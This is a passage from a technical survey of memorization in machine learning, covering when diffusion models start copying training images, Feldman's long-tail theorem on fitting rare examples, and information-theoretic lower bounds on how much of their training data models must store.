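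Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same dependence on dataset size in much larger models. They trained models with about 500 million parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. After 262,144 steps, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest dataset to 100% for the smaller ones. The training time before copying began grew roughly in proportion to dataset size. They saw the same pattern in a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion and in a diffusion model that generates text.

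Favero and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing what a model can learn into a part that is the same for any sample of similar images and a part specific to each training image. The shared part affects the loss on every image, so the model learns it at a speed that doesn't depend on dataset size. In a dataset of n images, the part specific to one image matters only for noisy inputs close to that image, which make up about 1/n of the training data. The training signal for it is therefore n times weaker, and learning it takes about n times as long. They prove a version of this for kernel regression, a simplified model, where it gives a lower limit on the time needed.

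In one experiment, they trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces, with no images in common, and started both from the same noise. Before copying began, the two models generated nearly identical faces. Later, their outputs diverged, and each model's faces came to resemble its own training set.

### Steps or exposures

Larger datasets delay copying, and not just because each image has appeared fewer times by any given step. Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset in every step, so that every image appeared equally often whatever the dataset's size, and the delay still grew in proportion to that size. Favero and colleagues likewise found that the number of steps before copying hardly changed between small batches and the full dataset.

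Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, got a different result on CIFAR-10. When they raised the batch size from 16 to 128 images, copying began after proportionally fewer steps, so the number of exposures per image stayed about the same. They used smaller batches, and the effect of batch size may level off as batches grow, but I don't know of an experiment that resolves the disagreement.

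Their review and experiments agree with the earlier work on the main points. They trained models with 3 million to 201 million parameters on datasets of 2,048 to 16,384 images. With more data, models started copying later and reached better quality before they did. Larger models started copying sooner but also reached better quality beforehand. If only the ratio of parameters to data mattered, larger models should have copied sooner and reached worse quality before copying began.

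### Stopping before copying begins

Image generators learn to produce good samples before they start copying, so developers can avoid most copying by stopping training in between. When Favero and colleagues stopped the model trained on 16,384 images at the point where copying would begin, none of its generated images were copies, and its FID was at its best, 5.4. With further training, its samples became less original and less varied. The loss on held-out images usually rises when copying begins, and developers can monitor it without searching for copies.

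When to stop training depends on the dataset. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a tenth as many images, copying should begin about ten times sooner. Training also has to stop earlier for a larger model, although the model will have learned more by then.

Early stopping doesn't help when there is too little data to learn from. Favero and colleagues showed this with strings from an artificial grammar, which a model needed about 4,096 examples to learn. A model trained on 256 strings produced valid output only once it was copying them. Before that, it had learned at most how neighboring symbols fit together, and most of its strings broke the grammar's rules.

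Marion and Wu think large image generators rarely copy mainly because copying starts so late in training. With hundreds of millions of images, it would start long after any affordable training run had ended. Duplicated images are an exception. An image that appears k times in a dataset of n images makes up k/n of the data instead of 1/n, so by the argument of Favero and colleagues, a model should learn it about k times sooner. An image with 100 copies among the 160 million training images that Nasr and colleagues counted for Stable Diffusion has the same share as a single image in a dataset of 1.6 million. This extends Favero and colleagues' argument beyond what they tested, but it fits the finding that most of the images Stable Diffusion copied had at least 100 near-duplicates.

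### Predicting copying from model and dataset size

*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, October 2026) gives a formula that predicts how strongly a model's output depends on its particular training set. The researchers train several models on different random samples of the same data and measure how much information one generated image carries about which model made it. They call this quantity model information. It is high when the models copy their training images and close to zero when they have all learned the same general distribution. Because it describes a model's output, it can't be compared with the bits per parameter that a language model stores.

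They measured it on ImageNet for four model sizes, from 6.7 million to 83 million parameters, and 12 dataset sizes, from 10 to 100,000 images, with four models for each combination. The formula for P parameters and N images has two parts:

model information ≈ F(P) + E(P, N)

F is the amount that remains even when all the models train on the same images, because training runs vary randomly and the estimate is biased. E comes from differences between training sets. E is nearly constant for small datasets, falls around a critical size Nc(P), and eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

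The shape of E comes from a simple, exactly solvable model in which the data have d independent dimensions. With fewer than d examples, the learned distribution covers only some of the dimensions and the model memorizes. With many more than d, the information falls to about d²/(4N). Real models change gradually rather than all at once, so Pai and colleagues assumed that the data consist of many groups with different values of d and added up the results. They fitted nine constants to the measurements.

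The models copied training images in nearly all samples when the datasets were smallest, in half of samples at about a quarter of the critical size, and in none just above the critical size. Just past that point, quality dropped as the models produced new but blurry images, which became sharp only with more data. Larger models had a larger critical size, so they needed more images to stop copying.

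That seems to conflict with the work of Bonnaire and colleagues, who found that the dataset size needed to avoid copying hardly changed with model size. But they stopped each model when it first produced good samples, and larger models reach that point sooner. In their experiments, the dataset size needed to avoid copying also grew as training continued. The formula has no term for training time, so it probably applies only to training runs like those it was based on.

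Pai and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the three smaller model sizes and predicting results for the largest. They also chose a dataset of 250,000 images, two and a half times the largest in the fit. Model information came within 7% of the prediction and FID within 15%, and none of the samples were copies, as predicted. The absence of copies was easy to predict with so many images. The predictions for the largest model on smaller datasets were a harder test, and they closely matched how copying declined as the dataset grew. This is good evidence for the formula among models of this kind, but the test extrapolated only one step in size, to a model far smaller than commercial generators.

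### Typical examples come out first

These measurements treat all training images alike, but models copy some earlier than others. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found that models copy prototypical images before rare ones. One might expect the opposite, since the remaining loss late in training comes mostly from unusual examples.

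Most of their experiments use artificial strings instead of images, because the rarity of a string can be calculated exactly. A grammar expands one symbol into two, each of those into two more, and so on through four levels, which gives 16 symbols. Each expansion has four alternatives. At one level, the researchers made some alternatives more common than others, following a power law, so a string's probability depends on how many common alternatives it uses. They trained on 20,000 different strings out of 6.4 billion possible ones and recorded when each training string first appeared in the model's output.

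Models copied strings earlier when their parts were common. Duplication of whole strings can't explain this, because each string occurred only once, though its parts occurred many times. Models also copied parts of strings before whole ones, starting with the most common parts. A check for whole copies can therefore miss a model that is already copying pieces.

Copying happened much faster in wider networks. At a width of 4,096, training strings made up more than 95% of the output within 4,000 passes over the data. At a width of 256, the share barely reached 10% after 100,000 passes.

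Models took more passes to copy datasets in which the rare choices came at the top of the grammar, like unusual kinds of object, than datasets in which they came near the bottom, like unusual textures. This gap was smaller in wider models, but that may only be because they copied faster overall, since the gap would shrink even if every stage sped up by the same factor. The preference for common strings appeared at both 25 million and 409 million parameters. The smallest model had the strongest bias toward copying the most common parts, which is some evidence that this bias weakens with size.

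The researchers then checked the result on 10,000 CelebA faces, using labels for 40 attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, to estimate how common each face was. A model with 109 million parameters copied faces with common combinations of attributes earlier than those with rare ones. This is more convincing because the test for copies is harder for typical faces to meet. It requires the nearest training image to be three times closer than the next, and a typical face tends to have other faces close to it. Before copying began, the model also generated too many common features. In a 63-million-parameter model, copying started later and the period of generating too many common features lasted longer.

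### Rare images that models retain but seldom generate

These results suggest that rare examples are not always the first a model reproduces. They are weaker evidence about what the model has stored, because an example counts only if it appears in a sample of the output. A model that generates mostly common faces has fewer chances to produce an unusual one.

López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, measure retention without relying on random samples. They give the network a training image, have it remove a fixed level of noise, and feed the output back in repeatedly. If the output stays close to the original image, the network has retained that image at that noise level. The image's critical scale is the highest noise level at which this happens.

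For a perfect fit to two images, where one has a small share θ of the data and the other is at distance d, the critical scale of the first is about

d / √(2 ln(1/θ))

Doubling the distance doubles the critical scale, while doubling the number of copies raises it by only about 4% if θ starts at 1 in 10,000. By this measure, a model can retain an isolated image about as strongly as a duplicated one that has close neighbors.

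To test this in trained networks, they added images of increasing strangeness to 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with 1 to 32 copies of each. The added images included ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, photographs of house numbers and colored handwritten digits. They then drew 100,000 samples from each model. Copies of an added image appeared only if the training set contained about eight or more copies of it, however strange it was. The critical scale also needed about eight copies to detect ordinary photographs, but only one to detect colored digits. Among the added images that never appeared in the samples, it flagged 88% of the colored digits and 26% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of images the model never trained on.

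Nasr and colleagues had seen a similar split in their CIFAR-10 models. When they used membership inference to detect which images a model had trained on, the easiest to detect were all visually unusual. The hardest were all duplicates, for the same reason that duplicated text has low leave-one-out scores. Yet duplicates were among the images the models were most likely to generate. Leave-one-out memorization can therefore be strongest for rare images even though most of the copies people find are of common ones.

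López Amado and colleagues did not vary model size in the experiment with unusual images, so it can't show whether larger models retain more of them. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that the strings a model copies become rarer on average as training continues. Since wider models move through training faster, they should start copying rare examples after fewer passes over the data.

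## Why accurate learning can require memorizing rare examples

Leave-one-out memorization tends to be highest for rare examples, even though each makes up a negligible share of the data. Feldman tried to explain why accurate models memorize such examples. Deep networks typically fit 95–100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, but often label only 50–80% of new examples correctly. Under the standard account of learning, fitting the training data this closely looks like a mistake, because fitting an outlier makes a model more complex without helping it on other data.

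Other theorists had already shown that fitting every label can be harmless. But Feldman and Zhang point out that in the cases those theorists studied, some standard algorithms do just as well without fitting every label. Feldman's result is stronger because it shows that on long-tailed data, every algorithm that fails to fit singletons loses accuracy.

### What the argument assumes

The data come from many subpopulations, and the learning algorithm isn't given the frequency of each one. It may be given the general pattern, for example that frequencies follow Zipf's law, but not which subpopulation has which frequency. A substantial share of the data must also come from subpopulations with a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, which tend to appear about once in the training set.

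The learner also can't work out a group's label from the other groups. Either the labels are unrelated, or finding the pattern that connects them would take too much computation.

Under these conditions, a learner can't tell a useful singleton from a worthless outlier, so its best policy is to memorize both. Ignoring a useful singleton would make it get much of that group wrong in future, while memorizing a worthless one does almost no harm because its group will hardly ever appear again.

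Feldman illustrates this with a dataset containing two kinds of group. For a sample of 1,000 examples, half of the data comes from 500 groups that each make up 0.1% of it, and the other half comes from 500,000 groups that each make up 0.0001%. About 184 of the more common groups and 500 of the rarer ones appear exactly once in the sample.

The 184 useful singletons come from groups that will supply 18.4% of future data, while the other 500 come from groups that will supply only 0.05%. A learner can't tell which singletons are useful, so it has to memorize all 684 or lose accuracy on that 18.4%.

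### The theorem

The simplest version of the theorem treats each group as a single item. There are N items, and the training set is n random draws from them. Each item's frequency is a random pick from a list of possible frequencies, rescaled so that they all add up to 1. The labels come from a separate random process. The theorem concerns the average error over all these random choices:

expected error ≥ optimal error + τ_1 × expected number of singletons not fitted

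A model fails to fit a singleton if the label it predicts differs from the one in the training data. The optimal error is the lowest error any algorithm could achieve with the same information, and it can be far above zero. The full theorem adds similar terms for items that appear twice, three times and so on.

The cost of each unfitted singleton is

τ_1 = E[α² (1 - α)^(n-1)] / E[α (1 - α)^(n-1)]

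where α is the frequency of an item and E is the average over the possible frequencies. The formula looks complicated, but τ_1 is just the expected frequency of an item given that it appeared exactly once. The derivation takes three steps.

1. An item with frequency α appears exactly once in n draws with probability nα(1 - α)^(n-1). It can appear in any of n positions, and the other n - 1 draws must all miss it.
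2. By Bayes' rule, once an item has appeared exactly once, the probability that its frequency is α is proportional to the original probability of α times α(1 - α)^(n-1). The factor n cancels out.
3. Averaging α with these updated probabilities puts one more factor of α in the numerator, which gives the formula for τ_1.

In the example with two kinds of group, 184 of the 684 singletons have a frequency of 1/n and the rest have a frequency near zero, so the average is about 0.27/n.

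The expected frequency of an item is also the chance that the next example will be that item, so getting the item wrong adds exactly that much to a model's expected error. To complete the proof, Feldman splits the expected error into a part from items in the training set and a part from items outside it. Labels carry no information about frequencies, so the learner can minimize each part separately. Fitting every training label reduces the first part to zero. For unseen items, the learner can only guess the most likely label. The optimal algorithm therefore fits every training label, and it doesn't need to know the frequencies.

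### The cost under Zipf's law

For the Zipf example with 50,000 kinds of item and n = 50,000 samples, Feldman calculates that each item that appears only once and that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to the expected error. This is less than 1/n, the item's frequency in the sample, because there are many rare kinds and some of them appear by luck.

About 17% of the samples are singletons. For a problem with ten equally common classes, where the optimal error is about 15%, Feldman puts the loss from not fitting them at about 7 percentage points. Multiplying the rounded figures gives 8 points, mainly because this counts every singleton as an error. An algorithm that guesses among ten classes is right a tenth of the time, which reduces the loss to about 7.2 points. With two classes, guessing is right half the time, so the loss is 4 points and the optimal error is 8.5%.

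The optimal error is so high because much of the future data will come from kinds that never appeared in training. By the Good–Turing estimate, these unseen kinds make up about the same share of future data as singletons do of the sample, which is 17%. Even the best algorithm gets nine-tenths of these wrong when there are ten classes. Failing to fit the singletons raises the total error from about 15% to 22%.

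The next table, calculated from the same distribution, divides the singletons by how common their kind is.

| Rank of the kind | Expected singletons | Average frequency of their kinds | Share of future data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1,000 | 10 | 5.2/n | 0.1% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,800 | 1.0/n | 5.5% |
| 10,001 to 50,000 | 5,700 | 0.2/n | 2.4% |

Two-thirds of the singletons come from the rarest kinds, but those kinds account for only about 30% of the possible loss. Most of the loss comes from kinds with a frequency of around 1/n.

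The rarest kind has a frequency of about 0.09/n. A learner that assumed every singleton was this rare would conclude that only about 1.5 percentage points were at stake instead of 8. Feldman argues that standard theory is a bad guide for a similar reason. Its upper limits on error have to hold even if every singleton is an outlier, so a learner that used them to decide how many labels to memorize would memorize no singletons.

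### From fitting to memorizing

A model can fit a singleton without memorizing it if the rest of the data is enough to predict the label. Feldman uses the leave-one-out score, mem(i), to connect the two:

P(wrong on i | trained with i) = P(wrong on i | trained without i) - mem(i)

If ten labels are equally likely, a model trained without the example gets it wrong 90% of the time. An algorithm whose scores never exceed 0.5 must get it wrong at least 40% of the time even after training on it, which adds at least 0.4 × τ_1 to its error.

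The average memorization score over a training set nearly equals the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data, so this gap is a direct measure of how much the model memorizes. For example, a network that fits 98% of its training labels and gets 70% of new examples right has an average score of about 0.28.

Limits on memorization increase error more when data is scarce or varied. Feldman calculates the added error from capping memorization scores at 0.5 for three ten-class problems with Zipf frequencies.

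| Kinds of item | Samples | Optimal error | Extra error from the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Suppose a dataset of 60,000 people contains 50,000 from one population and 10,000 from another that is just as varied. The same cap then lowers accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller population as for the larger one.

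Differential privacy imposes a limit of this kind by guaranteeing that no single training example can change a model's output by much. A smaller value of its parameter ε means a stricter guarantee. With ten equally likely labels, a private algorithm can fit an unpredictable singleton with probability at most about e^ε/10, or 27% at ε = 1. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a different mathematical model to analyze DP-SGD, a widely used private training method. They prove that models trained this way have much larger error on the long-tailed subpopulation than overall.

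### Mislabeled examples

An accurate learner may also have to memorize some wrong labels, for the same reason. When a group has only one training example, that example's label is the only evidence about the group. If that label is more likely to be right than any other, the learner does best to trust it, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

Feldman measures this with a confidence margin κ, the probability that the observed label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label. Not fitting a singleton then adds κ × τ_1 to the expected error. Suppose an annotator replaces 20% of the labels with a random choice from ten classes. A singleton's label is then correct with probability 82%, and each other label has a probability of 2%, so κ is 0.8. About 18% of the singleton labels are wrong, but fitting none of the singletons still adds 80% as much error as it would with perfect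 labels.

This argument doesn't apply to a mislabeled example from a group with many correctly labeled members, because the learner can infer the right label from the others and memorizing the wrong one can only hurt. The argument also weakens as noise increases, because κ falls toward zero. Li and colleagues caution that memorization may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. Feldman thinks the argument still holds for most benchmark datasets, since few of their labels are wrong and those are mostly on atypical examples.

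### Continuous data and coupling

The simple version of the theorem doesn't apply to photographs because the exact same picture almost never appears twice. If a trained model were altered to mislabel every training picture and nothing else, its accuracy on new pictures would hardly change. Fitting a training picture therefore affects accuracy on new pictures only if it also changes the model's predictions for similar ones.

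Feldman calls this connection coupling and measures it with a number λ_1 between 0 and 1. For a singleton, he compares the model's prediction probabilities on the training example with those on a random member of the same group. The two may differ by at most 1 - λ_1 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of labels. If they are always the same, λ_1 is 1. Each unfitted singleton then adds at least λ_1 × τ_1 to the expected error.

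A nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each new example the label of the closest training example, has perfect coupling if the groups are compact and far apart. Feldman also proves strong coupling for linear classifiers that separate their training examples by a wide margin, if different groups point in nearly unrelated directions. In his example, the proof works if the number of dimensions is on the order of n², where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, that means billions of dimensions. Coupling may well hold with far fewer, but the proof doesn't show it.

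Feldman argues only by analogy that deep networks probably show coupling too, because their last layers behave somewhat like nearest-neighbor and linear classifiers. He and Zhang later tested this on ImageNet and other image collections.

The extended theorem also assumes that groups don't overlap and that every member of a group has the same label. Real groups share features, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can use memorized rare features to handle new combinations of them. Memorizing a rare example could therefore be more useful than the theorem implies, because it could help with examples outside its own group. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) and *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025)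 extend the argument from labels to whole training examples.

### If few frequencies are near 1/n

A dataset can contain many singletons that aren't worth memorizing. In the example with two kinds of group, suppose that 25 groups with a frequency of 2% each replace the 500 groups with a frequency of 0.1% each. A sample of 1,000 examples still contains about 500 singletons. But the common groups now appear about 20 times each, so practically every singleton comes from a group with a frequency of one in a million. Getting all of these groups wrong raises the error rate by about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 18.4 in the original example.

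Feldman proves a general version of this. If no group's frequency lies between some low value θ and a level well above 1/n, then τ_1 is at most 2θ, however many singletons there are. He also proves a lower limit on the cost:

τ_1 ≥ (1/5n) × share of data from groups with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n

In these results, the need for memorization depends on the size of the dataset as well as on the distribution. For a group with a frequency of one in a million, memorizing a singleton is worthless in a sample of 1,000 but useful in a sample of a million.

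Memorization can be necessary even without a long tail. Brown and colleagues consider n samples drawn from n equally common groups. About 37% of the samples are singletons, and all of them are useful because each represents a group with frequency 1/n. A long tail adds useless singletons, which a learner has to memorize along with the useful ones. As the number of samples grows to several times the number of groups, the singletons gradually disappear, and so does the need to memorize.

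A model can need to fit its training data closely even when the data has no subpopulations. *Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) studies linear regression with more dimensions than training examples, and defines memorization as low training error. With twice as many dimensions as examples and a noise variance of 0.01, the best predictions require a training error of at most about 0.0002 according to the paper's formula, or about one-fiftieth of the noise variance. This supports the general idea that fitting noise can help, but the mechanism does not involve rare examples.

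### If the learner can tell which examples matter

A learner that knew every group's frequency could ignore the outliers. In Feldman's example with two kinds of group, ignoring them would add at most 1/n to its error. It would still have to memorize the useful singletons, because knowing that a group is common doesn't reveal its label. Brown and colleagues point out that a learner that knew the whole distribution, labels included, could ignore the training data.

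Real learners have neither kind of knowledge, but they may be able to tell unusual examples from mislabeled ones. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the images were atypical and another 20% had random labels. They ranked the images by the probability the network gave each image's assigned label. Under ordinary training, the atypical and mislabeled images overlapped heavily in this ranking, and by the end of training it could not separate them.

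They then trained with random flips and crops of the 20% of images that the network found hardest in each pass. The atypical images moved up the ranking, while the mislabeled ones stayed at the bottom. So a learner may not have to memorize every wrong label to learn the unusual examples.

The main premise still holds despite this result, because flipping and cropping a picture does not reveal how common its group is. The researchers also assigned the random labels to randomly chosen images, many of which presumably had similar, correctly labeled neighbors. Feldman's theory doesn't require memorization for those images.

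### If other examples predict the label

If a learner can infer a singleton's label from the rest of the data, the theorem still holds, but the learner can fit that label without memorizing it. Pretraining on a large dataset can make this inference possible. *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* (2022) describes classifiers trained privately on features from networks pretrained on other images. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10.

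| Pretraining data | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1K | 91.0% | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| ImageNet-21K (larger) | 96.6% | 96.0% | 94.6% |

At ε = 0.01, a private algorithm can barely beat chance on an unpredictable singleton. Yet with the better features, accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points. By contrast, Feldman cites a private classifier for photographs of house numbers that reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same kind of model without privacy.

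A network with good features therefore needs to memorize few CIFAR-10 labels. This limits how far the argument applies to models that developers adapt from a larger one. But the network may have memorized rare examples during pretraining, which had no privacy guarantee, so the result doesn't show that the whole process can work without memorization. CIFAR-10 also has only ten broad classes, so it may have fewer isolated groups than most data.

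### From learning algorithms to model size

Feldman's theorem applies to learning algorithms regardless of how many parameters their models have. A network of any size has higher expected error if it fails to fit its singletons. The theorem supports a conclusion about model size only if some models are too small to fit the singletons along with everything else they have to learn. In that case, each singleton such a model misses, useful or useless, adds τ_1 to its expected error, and a larger model can avoid this added error.

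The labels alone take very little capacity to store. In the Zipf example, the sample contains about 8,500 singletons, and a label from ten classes takes 3.3 bits, so the labels total about 28,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they would fit in fewer than 8,000 parameters. But a model also has to recognize each group to apply the right label. The theorem doesn't specify how much capacity that takes, so it can't be used to predict the size at which a model becomes too small.

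Measured capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves the same for a simple memory that links each input token to an output token. A model without room for everything would do best to drop singletons, the items that appeared only once, because they are expected to be the least frequent. Under the Zipf distribution, a singleton has an expected frequency of about 0.47/n, less than half the 1.1/n for an item that appeared twice.

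*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) turns this idea into a scaling law for facts. It assumes that topics follow a Zipf-like distribution and that a model recalls facts down to a certain frequency rank, which extends to rarer facts as the number of parameters grows. The resulting formula fits the measurements well within each model family, but the fit supports this explanation only indirectly, because the formula combines three assumed power laws that can't be tested separately with these data.

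Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) prove in *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* that a linear classifier can't reduce its error below a certain level on long-tailed data, while a nonlinear one with room to memorize can. The gap in error shrinks as the tail gets shorter, as the theory predicts. The comparison shows that limited capacity can reduce accuracy, although the two classifiers differ in kind as well as in size.

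An experiment with an image network also fits the theory. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained a network on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very few examples of some classes. With an added penalty that stops memorization, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 examples, while accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved. A class with 80 examples could still consist largely of singletons if its pictures vary enough. But the penalty may also have blocked other kinds of learning that small classes depend on.

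The other experiment removed many of a trained network's parameters. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reports that this hardly changes the network's overall accuracy but reduces its accuracy on rare examples. One would expect this if fitting rare examples takes extra capacity. However, a network that loses parameters after training may behave differently from one that was small from the start.

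## Where the argument for necessary memorization stops

Feldman's theorem shows that an accurate learner has to fit the labels of rare examples, but not that it has to keep the examples themselves, which would take far more storage. A label from ten classes takes 3.3 bits, while an uncompressed CIFAR-10 photograph takes 24,576. A classifier could learn that one odd picture shows a bobsled and retain only enough of it to recognize similar ones.

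### Tasks that force a learner to keep whole examples

Brown and colleagues construct tasks in which an accurate learner has to keep most of each rare example, including parts irrelevant to the task. They call what the model keeps unintended memorization and measure it relative to the true data distribution.

One of the tasks is a simplified version of predicting text. Each group has its own reference string of d random bits. A training example gives the group's number and the start of its string, up to a random point, and the label is the next bit. Random errors flip some of the bits. The model then has to predict the next bit for a new example from one of the groups, which stops at a different random point.

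For a group with one training example, that example is the only evidence about the string. Any of its bits might be the answer to a test question, so the learner has to keep them all. This includes the errors, which are useless for prediction, because the learner can't tell which bits are wrong.

Brown and colleagues prove that as a learner's error approaches the minimum, its model must hold nearly all the information in the singletons. The next table applies their formula to strings of 1,000 bits, with 10% of bits flipped and as many groups as training examples. In this setting, each singleton contains about 500 bits of information on average.

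| Error above the optimum | Minimum bits held per singleton | Minimum irrelevant bits per singleton |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 | 235 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 465 | 199 |
| 1 percentage point | 291 | 25 |

With 10,000 groups, a correction for the group numbers lowers the last column by about 13 bits. The requirement weakens quickly because using the singletons improves accuracy by only about 6 percentage points in this example. A learner one point short of the optimum therefore loses about a sixth of that gain.

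Unlike Feldman's theorem, the result also sets a minimum size for the model, because a model can't hold more bits about its data than it takes to write the model down. With 10,000 groups and 10,000 training examples, an optimal model needs at least 1.8 million bits, or about 500,000 parameters at 3.6 bits each.

The other main task resembles image labeling. Examples in the same group share the values of a few randomly chosen bits, and their other bits are random. The model has to name the group a new example comes from. With one training example per group, the model can't tell the shared bits from the random ones, so its best strategy is to store every example in full and pick the one that matches the new example in the most places. The strongest lower bound proved for this task requires the model to hold about 72% of the singletons' bits. Brown and colleagues conjecture that the true figure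 is close to 100%.

The theorems establish how much information a model must store, but not that anyone could extract it. Brown and colleagues tried to extract it from models trained on the second task, with 500 groups and 500 training examples of 1,000 bits. About 170 bits were fixed in each group. Using only a model's output probabilities and a singleton's label, the better of two attacks recovered essentially every bit from a linear classifier and 97.7% of the bits from a small neural network. In one training run, an attack could already recover almost 90% of the bits while the network still misclassified nearly every new example from the singletons' groups.

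### What the proof assumes

The argument assumes that the groups are independent, so that learning about one doesn't help with another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language or images. They expect weaker results to hold whenever examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner can't tell which is which, but they haven't proved it.

The proof also needs data to be scarce enough that many groups have only one example. In the image-like task, more examples from a group help the learner identify its fixed bits, because the random bits soon differ between examples. After ten examples, fewer than two of the 830 random bits would still match by chance. The learner can then store a small selection of the fixed bits and ignore the rest, so the model can be much smaller than one trained on less data.

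### How more examples reduce the requirement

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, by Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, works out how fast the requirement falls. The paper measures the same quantity under the name excess memorization, and writes it as

excess memorization = I(model; data) - I(model; θ)

where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, and θ stands for the unknown parameters of the true distribution. The second term removes what the model has learned about the distribution itself.

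In the simplest problem, the learner sees n points from a cluster in d dimensions and has to tell new members of the cluster from background points. Each coordinate of a background point is random with mean 0 and variance 1. Each coordinate of a cluster member is λ times the matching coordinate of θ, plus enough noise to bring the coordinate's overall variance to 1.

With d = 10,000 and λ = 0.2, two members of the cluster have a correlation of only 0.04 in each coordinate. Multiplying their matching coordinates and summing the products gives about 400 on average, compared with 0 for a member and a background point, and both totals typically vary by about 100. A classifier can therefore use one training example to label new points with an error of about 2.5%, but only by combining weak evidence from thousands of coordinates.

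The minimum excess memorization for that error follows in three steps.

1. To reach 2.5% error, the model must hold about 5 bits of information about a new member of the cluster.
2. The model knows about new members only through the training example, which is weakly related to them. At most a fraction λ^4, or 0.16%, of what it holds about the training example can also be information about a new member. It must therefore hold at least 5/0.0016, or about 3,100 bits.
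3. At most a fraction λ^2, or 4%, of those bits can be information about θ, which leaves about 3,000 bits of excess memorization.

For n examples, the minimum is 3,000/n bits, or about 300 bits with ten examples and 30 with 100. In general, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu set λ in proportion to d^(-1/4), which makes a single example just sufficient. The minimum is then on the order of d/n bits.

A simple algorithm matches this minimum to within a logarithmic factor for up to about √d examples. It averages the n examples and keeps about d/n of the coordinates. Averaging reduces the noise in each coordinate, so the learner needs fewer coordinates.

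How fast the requirement falls depends on the problem. In a version with bits instead of real numbers, it also falls as d/n at first, but it nearly vanishes once there are somewhat more than √d examples, because a majority vote then recovers θ. In the image-like task from Brown and colleagues, the requirement falls as d/4^n, so each extra example cuts it to a quarter.

The amount of memorization required also depends on how alike the members of a group are. If λ were 0.5 instead of 0.2, a learner would need to memorize only about 60 bits from a single example under the formula, regardless of the number of dimensions. High-dimensional examples force a learner to memorize a lot only when the useful evidence is spread thinly across their dimensions.

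When the data contains many clusters, the requirements for each cluster roughly add up, which shows that excess memorization can be necessary even when there are few singletons. With k equally common clusters and k log k examples, there are almost no singletons, and Brown and colleagues' bound is weak. But a typical cluster has only about log k examples, so in the first of these problems the model must still hold on the order of d/log k bits about each such cluster.

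### A counterpart that doesn't memorize

A result from October 2025 on stochastic convex optimization seems to support the opposite conclusion. In stochastic convex optimization, a learner chooses parameters from a convex set, and the loss on each example is a convex function of those parameters. In 2024, Idan Attias and colleagues proved that memorization is unavoidable in one such problem. For every sufficiently accurate learner, there is a data distribution on which an adversary with access to the model can identify a large share of the training examples while rarely mistaking an unseen example for a training example.

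*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) shows that any learner for this problem has a counterpart that avoids this. The counterpart uses a random matrix to compress the trained parameters to a much shorter list, adds noise, and expands the list back to the original length. Any adversary that can then identify a fixed share of the training data is at least as likely to mistake unseen examples for training data. On average, the counterpart's generalization error is almost the same as the original's.

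Generalization error here means test loss minus training loss, so a model can have a low value without being accurate. The loss in this problem is the negative inner product of the parameters and the example. A learner that ignores its data and sets every parameter to zero memorizes and learns nothing, but its loss is zero on every example, so its generalization error is zero.

The same thing happens in Feldman's Zipf example with ten classes. Not fitting singletons raises test error, but it raises training error more, so the gap between the two shrinks from about 15 percentage points to 7.

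In an appendix, Sefidgaran and colleagues extend their result to test loss, so for this problem a counterpart can have comparable accuracy too. But they choose the compression to suit the data distribution, which a real learner doesn't know. The counterpart's parameter vector also exceeds the original problem's length limit of 1. In the setting that Attias and colleagues studied, its squared length grows at least as fast as n^3. With this loss, a vector that points even slightly in the right direction can reach an arbitrarily low loss if it is long enough. Removing the limit therefore makes the problem easier, and the proof that memorization is necessary no longer applies.

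None of this contradicts the long-tail theorem, which concerns error on many unrelated groups. The convex problem has no such groups, and one set of parameters applies to all the data. Memorization also means fitting labels in the long-tail theorem, while in the convex problem it means revealing which examples were in the training set.

### Using rare items in new combinations

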